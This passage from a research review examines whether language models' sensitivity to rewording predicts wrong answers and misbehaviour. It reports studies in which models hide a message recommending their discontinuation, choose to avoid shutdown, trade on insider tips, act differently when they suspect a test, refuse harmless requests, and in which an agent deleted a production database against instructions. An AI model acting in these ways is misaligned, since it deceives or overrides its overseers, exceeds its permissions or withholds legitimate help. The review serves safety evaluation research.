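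On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model judged Gemma-2's written replies, the standard deviation was about half a point and the average accuracy was 90%.

The ranking of models also became more consistent across templates. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means that the models rank in the same order under both. Each row compares the same models under both kinds of scoring.

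| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

MATH didn't benefit because its conventional scoring program already recognises different ways of writing the same expression. SimpleQA, the sixth benchmark, had no conventional method to compare.

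Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their results support this for average accuracy, but less so for single questions. They had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was still right under some templates and wrong under others for 27% of the questions, and for 48% of those from GPQA Diamond. These changes largely cancel out in the averages.

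Ganesh and colleagues also chose each model's answer by its probability, so some of the instability they found may come from the scoring. A judge can't check this in their data because the models didn't write out replies.

Scoring faults can make the link between flips and clean errors look stronger or weaker than it is, depending on which answers are scored wrongly. The invented model in the first section made 200 errors on 1,000 questions, and its flips predicted them with an AUROC of 0.73. Suppose the scorer wrongly rejects 100 of the model's stable right answers to the clean questions but accepts the same answers to the paraphrases. This adds 100 apparent errors, all of which flip, and the AUROC rises to 0.79. If the scorer instead rejects those 100 answers only on the paraphrases, the extra flips are all on questions the model answered correctly, and the AUROC falls to 0.67.

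### A measure that leaves out corrected errors

Researchers often measure robustness by how much performance drops under perturbation. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out a flaw in the usual formula:

performance drop rate = 1 − (average score on the perturbed versions ÷ score on the original)

When a model gets the original question wrong, its score is zero, so the drop can't be divided by that score. If every perturbed version is wrong too, researchers set the drop to zero. If some are right, they leave the question out.

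In one of Ackerman and colleagues' examples, Llama2-chat read a passage and wrongly answered "yes" to "is the derivative of a continuous function always continuous?" It correctly answered "no" when the question was in capitals, and when the question began with a capital letter but had no question mark. This question doesn't count towards the drop rate, even though perturbing it reveals the model's error on the original wording.

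Under this measure, only right answers can appear sensitive, because errors on unperturbed inputs either score zero or are excluded. It therefore cannot show any link between sensitivity and those errors. Ackerman and colleagues propose a measure that treats gains and losses equally, based on Cohen's *h*, a standard way to compare two proportions. On factual questions from PopQA, Mixtral's average change was −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average size of the change, ignoring direction, was 0.16, so many answers improved under perturbation while others got worse.

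### Paraphrases that change the question

Paraphrases that change a question's meaning can flip the model's answer to any question, including those it originally answered correctly. These flips usually hide the link between sensitivity to perturbation and failures on unperturbed inputs. A scorer that marks right answers to paraphrases wrong has the same effect.

Some bad paraphrases pass even careful checks. On GSM8K, people agreed with Faghih and colleagues' automatic check on 92.4% of the paraphrases they examined. The researchers then kept only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, which raised agreement to about 97.7%. They measured how often the grade of the original answer differed from the most common grade across the paraphrases. After the GPT-5 filter, this rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, so roughly half of that model's apparent instability may have come from bad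 paraphrases. For Llama-3 8B, a much weaker model, it fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. Bad paraphrases matter most for strong models because those models have little instability of their own.

Vague questions can inflate the link between sensitivity to perturbation and error, because a reasonable answer may be marked wrong and may also change when the question is paraphrased. Ganesh and colleagues found that most of Llama3-8B-Instruct's unstable answers on TruthfulQA were to questions that needed clarification or had an unusual correct answer. When asked "What is the best medicine?", for example, the model sometimes answered that it depends on the condition and sometimes that it is laughter.

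### Randomness in decoding

Random decoding adds answer changes that the perturbation did not cause. If a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, two runs on the same question will disagree 48% of the time, compared with about 2% if the probabilities are 99% and 1%. These extra changes are therefore concentrated on questions where the probability is split more evenly, and errors are usually more common there too.

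Random decoding can strengthen the measured link between sensitivity and errors, as in Lu and colleagues' comparison of prompts. The changed answers are still useful warnings of errors, but researchers can't attribute them to the perturbation, since resampling would have produced them as well. To isolate the effect of wording, a study has to turn off random decoding or subtract the disagreement between repeated runs of the same question.

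Diffusion language models can fill in several words of a reply at once, whereas most language models write one word after another. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) reports that filling in words in parallel made accuracy vary more between nearly identical prompts. A measurement of such a model's sensitivity would therefore partly reflect a decoding setting chosen for speed.

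### Memorised benchmark questions

A model that has memorised a benchmark question can answer it correctly but fail on its paraphrases. The model is then sensitive on an input it got right, which hides the link between sensitivity and errors on unperturbed inputs. If enough of the correct answers are memorised, the link can even reverse, so that the model is more sensitive on the questions it answers correctly.

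Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured this effect with Llama-2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Rewording the questions lowered these models' accuracy by an average of 18.7 percentage points more than the original Llama-2's. Models trained only on the benchmark's legitimate training questions showed no such effect.

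The comparison with the original Llama-2 matters because paraphrases can be harder than the original wording. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, rewording lowered the scores of even the models without this training by about 21 points. Without that baseline, Xiao and Cheng would have mistaken the difficulty of the paraphrases for widespread memorisation.

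Several other studies treat lower performance on paraphrased questions as a sign of memorisation. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) found that Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy on reworded science questions. *SPENCE* (2026) reports that models got worse at turning questions into database queries as the wording moved further from the original. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) replaced the names in exam questions with indirect descriptions and found the largest drops in law and ethics, whose questions were especially common online. Memorisation could explain all three results, but the rewording could also have made the questions harder. An indirect description, for example, requires the model to work out who or what the question is about.

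Memorisation seems to have had little effect on most of the 47 public models that Xiao and Cheng examined, all from 2024 or earlier. The median extra loss from rewording was zero, and 95% of the values were below 3.5 points. The largest was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. This test can miss a model that has trained on paraphrases of the test questions, because the model may do well on those too. Xiao and Cheng could detect such models only by comparing these results with results on newly written questions.

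Faghih and colleagues argue that memorisation can't fully explain sensitivity, because rewording also corrects errors. If memorisation were the main cause, rewording should produce far more new errors than corrections. GPT-4.1 got 94% of the original GSM8K questions right. The most common grade across paraphrases was "wrong" for 1.9% of those questions and "right" for 22.4% of the ones it had got wrong, so new errors made up about 1.8% of all questions and corrections about 1.3%.

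Users rarely type a benchmark question word for word, so a deployed model can rely less on memorised answers. Where memorisation is common, sensitivity may therefore predict errors better in use than benchmark results suggest.

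## Does sensitivity predict misbehaviour as well as wrong answers?

No published study appears to have tested directly whether sensitivity to perturbation predicts misbehaviour, meaning conduct that breaks a developer's or user's rules, such as helping with a harmful request, deceiving someone or cheating on a task. To test this, researchers would reword ordinary requests, record where the model's conduct changed, and check whether it had misbehaved more often on the original versions of those requests than on the others. Recent studies have measured how much conduct varies with wording, or have forecast how often misbehaviour will occur, but have not used that variation to predict misbehaviour.

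### Why evidence about wrong answers may not carry over

A model can misbehave without giving a wrong answer, for example when it breaks a rule by giving accurate instructions for something dangerous.

Misbehaviour can also be much rarer than wrong answers. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, built 11 scenarios in which a model could act against people's wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the model. They typically saw no such behaviour in the first versions, so they revised the scenarios until some appeared.

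A model's behaviour may also depend on whether the situation looks like a test. Some models in these scenarios wrote that they suspected they were being tested. If every rewording keeps the details that raise this suspicion, a model's good behaviour will look stable in testing but may disappear in use. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a related problem in versions of GPT-4o trained partly on insecure code. These models gave harmful or hostile answers more often when the prompt included coding-related context. A tester who paraphrased the prompts without adding that context would have underestimated the problem.

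Many wrong answers are guesses, which change easily when the input is perturbed, whereas misbehaviour may come from a firm tendency or happen because the model hasn't learned the rule it breaks.

### A rule broken under every wording

Suppose a company forbids its AI office assistant, which has access to email, from sending salary data to contractors. The rule is in a handbook that the assistant can't see, and the address book doesn't show who is a contractor. A manager asks the assistant to send the salary table to Dana, a contractor. The assistant sends it whichever of six wordings the manager uses, including "Send Dana the salary table" and "Could Dana get a copy of the salary table?"

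The assistant's sensitivity is zero both on this request and when the manager asks it to send the table to an employee who is allowed to see it. Measuring sensitivity to rewording can't distinguish the violation from the permitted action, because no rewording gives the assistant the information it lacks.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on cases where they could not see facts that determined whether an action was allowed. The agents broke the rules in 95.3% of the risky cases. With the policy in the prompt, they still broke it in 122 of 300 cases.

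Misbehaviour can be fairly stable when the prompt is reworded, even if the model has all the information it needs. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) studied models that abandon correct answers under pressure from a user. The researchers wrote three more paraphrases of each kind of pressure. On a log-odds scale, differences between kinds of pressure were 2.1 times as large as those between paraphrases of the same kind.

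### Refusing harmful requests

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small open models 876 harmful requests and collected 20 replies to each, at four levels of randomness in decoding. A language-model judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the replies did not all get the same label. The wording of each request stayed the same, so these differences came from resampling.

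Within each model, requests with higher compliance rates had less stable labels, with rank correlations of −0.47 to −0.70. But Larsen calculated compliance and stability from the same 20 replies, so much of this correlation follows from how the two are defined. Larsen measures stability as the share of replies with the most common label. If a model complies with a request on a share *p* of runs and refuses on the rest, stability is 1 − *p* whenever *p* is below one half, so it falls as compliance rises. Also, when a model changes from refusal to compliance, the tester has already seen the failure, so the change hardly predicts it.

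The comparison between models doesn't support the claim.

| Model | Replies that refused | Requests with a changed label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 27.7% |

Gemma was the steadiest of the four models but refused least often. It complied fully in about 7% of its replies, compared with 1% for Qwen 3, whose labels changed on the most requests. Four models are too few to establish a trend.

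Some of the changes came from the judge. With randomness turned off, Qwen 2.5 gave the same reply five times to each of 154 requests, but the judge labelled the identical replies differently for nine of those requests.

### Refusing harmless requests

Refusing a harmless request is also a failure, and it is easier to study because it is common. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) took harmless requests that models had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym not associated with harm. Across eight models, refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points when the paper's analysis had linked the replaced word to refusal, and changed by at most 2 points when it had not.

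A paraphrase that kept the important word would therefore have revealed few of these failures. To find out whether changes in response predict wrongful refusals, researchers would also need to know how often the same edits change a model's response to harmless requests it accepts.

Some wrongful refusals persist when the wording changes. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more often when told that a request came from a lawyer or a supreme court. Llama refused 11 and 12 of 200 requests with two wordings of the lawyer's introduction, and 15 and 16 with two wordings of the court's, though the totals don't show whether it refused the same requests each time. But rewording the lawyer's introduction raised another model's refusals, those of Apertus, from 34 to 57.

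A changed response may also be reasonable. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), requests for a list of local doctors or nursing homes were never refused, but requests framed around advice or trust were refused 64% to 84% of the time. A model might sensibly agree to list doctors but decline to say which one to trust.

### Changing the details of a scenario

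In *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*, the research group Aithos tested how wording affects whether a model breaks the law. Each model played a trading agent for a struggling company and received a merger tip that it was not allowed to use. Aithos wrote 36 variations of the scenario, changing names, punctuation, formatting or wording, and ran seven models 300 times on each.

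GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude 4 Sonnet refused to trade on the tip. The other four models often traded on it, at rates that depended heavily on trivial details. Llama 3.3 70B broke the law in 77% of runs when the company had its original name, WhiteStone, in 43% when it was called Meridian Partners, and in 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management.

In this scenario, the sensitive models were also the ones that broke the law under the original wording. This is the most direct support for the per-model claim among these studies, but it is weak. The three models that never broke the law couldn't vary in how often they broke it, so they were certain to look insensitive. One scenario also can't show how the models behave on ordinary requests.

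All four models broke the law more often in the original scenario than they did on average across the variations. Aithos suggests that the original contains subtle cues that encourage insider trading, or that the models learned to imitate the published study it came from. Selection could also explain the difference. Researchers who revise a scenario until it produces misbehaviour tend to end up with wording that produces an unusual amount of it, so most further changes will reduce the rate. Järviniemi and colleagues warn about this problem and tried to limit it by testing their revisions on randomly chosen versions of each scenario. Anthropic similarly advises caution about the frequencies in its case studies of misbehaviour, because it deliberately searched for interesting failures.

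Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of their scenarios independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Six of the features were strategic, such as a conflict between the model's goal and people's goals, or a threat to replace the model. These explained about as much of the variation in misbehaviour as the six non-strategic features did.

The non-strategic group included explicit instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour or to act independently. These instructions should affect conduct, and they had some of the largest effects, so this result doesn't show that trivial details mattered as much as strategic ones. The name of the tag that marked the model's reasoning, an incidental detail, had very little effect on average. Adding irrelevant content made misbehaviour more common in Anthropic's models and less common in Meta's. Larger effects that go in opposite directions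 in different scenarios can cancel out in these averages, so the averages don't contradict the swings that Aithos found in one scenario.

### Agents and reworded tasks

In *Same Intent, Different Actions*, Kim (2026) tested agents on 52 harmful tasks, each worded six ways in Korean. The wordings differed in politeness and in whether the user claimed authority, urgency or responsibility for the outcome. None of these differences made the task acceptable. Kim ran each wording three times on three sizes of Qwen3 and counted how often the agent's actions broke a safety rule.

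| Form of request | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.0% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Polite | 1.9% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Indirect | 1.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Claims authority | 1.9% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Urgent | 5.8% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
| User takes responsibility | 0.6% | 4.5% | 6.4% |

The models whose violation rates varied more across forms of the request also broke more rules when the request was neutral. But there are only three models, all from one family, and a model with almost no violations can't vary much. Each figure comes from 156 runs, so the 8B model's 5.8% is nine violations. It had none on neutral requests, so there were no failures there for sensitivity to predict. The test environment also contained a label naming the form of the request, so the wording may not have caused all of the variation.

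Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness to rewording and rule violations in 15 models, some released in 2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, with five paraphrases of each. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the reworded customer-service tasks. Several lost much more on the general tasks, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a different search.

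A language-model judge checked whether the agents followed rules such as verifying a customer's identity and refunding the right amount. Recent models broke fewer rules, and the latest ones were generally somewhat more robust to rewording. Robustness and rule-following could therefore be correlated across models simply because newer models are better at both. Rabanser and colleagues didn't test whether one predicts the other. Their robustness measure counts completed tasks, so it doesn't show whether rewording changes how often an agent breaks a rule.

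They do suggest a practical use for rewording. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and they argue that testing different wordings of the instruction would have shown whether the agent reliably obeyed it. This is plausible, but nobody ran the test before the incident. They also warn that an agent can be consistent and robust while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

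Any such test has to allow for the variation between identical runs, which can be large for agents. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) had agents repeat 50 tasks under the same conditions, and their scores varied on 18% to 46% of the tasks, depending on the model.

### Forecasting rare misbehaviour

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did test prediction, but from a request's *elicitation probability* (the chance that a reply to it shows a particular behaviour) rather than from sensitivity to rewording. Tiny probabilities matter when a model has many users. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

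Their method uses the riskiest requests in a small test to forecast the riskiest ones in a large deployment. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches. For large *n*, they assume that

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*⁻ᵏ

where *C* and *k* are constants fitted to the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. The left side then falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. The formula implies that it falls by another third each time *n* grows tenfold, so one request in 100,000 would have an elicitation probability of at least 13%.

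Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 such requests. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different system prompts, each assigning it a job and a personality, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability of a misaligned choice among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.14 on questions where no sampled prompt had made the misaligned choice more likely than not. Developers would most need a forecast in those cases.

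These results suggest that variation in a model's behaviour across contexts can help predict its behaviour in new ones, provided the test requests resemble those in deployment. But multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what an agent does, as the title of *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) suggests.

Unlike sensitivity, elicitation probability distinguishes a request that produces misbehaviour on 1% of runs from one that produces it on 99%. The model's behaviour is equally stable on both, so measuring how much it changes would make them look equally risky.

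Researchers can also estimate misbehaviour directly from ordinary requests, without rewording them. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI researchers had new models respond to earlier users' conversations and counted the misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. In a companion study, OpenAI used WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, to estimate misbehaviour rates for three GPT-5 models. The estimates were off by a factor of about three on average.

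### Could unstable conduct reveal a narrow rule?

The main argument for using sensitivity to predict misbehaviour is that unstable behaviour suggests a narrowly learned rule. If changing a company's name can double how often a model commits insider trading, the model probably hasn't learned a general rule against it. It may have learned to refuse only when a request resembles its training examples. It should then also misbehave on some ordinary requests that don't resemble them, so the same defect would cause both the sensitivity and the misbehaviour.

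*Mood Matters* (2026) found evidence of such a rule in how models respond to different grammatical forms. The test model refused 100% of harmful requests phrased as commands and 98% of those phrased as statements. It also refused harmless requests most often in these forms, at 25% and 30%. The model therefore seems to treat grammar as a sign of harm, which could explain both its sensitivity to phrasing and some of its wrongful refusals. But grammar was only part of the rule, because suppressing its influence inside the model led to harmful compliance in only 8% of cases.

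Researchers could test the argument further by training a model to behave consistently and checking whether it misbehaves less on ordinary requests. As with wrong answers, the training might only make the failures more consistent.

Even if the argument is right, false alarms could make sensitivity impractical as a warning. Suppose a model misbehaves on 100 of a million requests, and rewording changes its conduct on half of those 100 and on 5% of the rest. The AUROC is 0.725, almost the same as for the invented model in the first section, where half of the flags marked errors. Here, rewording flags about 50,000 requests, but only 50 of them involve misbehaviour, and it misses the other 50 cases.

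Sensitivity also loses some of its advantage over direct checking when the failure is misbehaviour rather than a wrong answer, because deciding whether an agent's conduct has changed often requires a judge that can recognise a violation. A developer with such a judge could apply it to the original response without rewording the input.

Rewording is more clearly useful for finding violations that a single version of a test would miss. Kim's follow-up experiment used four forms of each request. Qwen3-32B broke a rule on 12 of the 52 harmful tasks with the form that had the highest violation rate, and on nine more with at least one of the other three.
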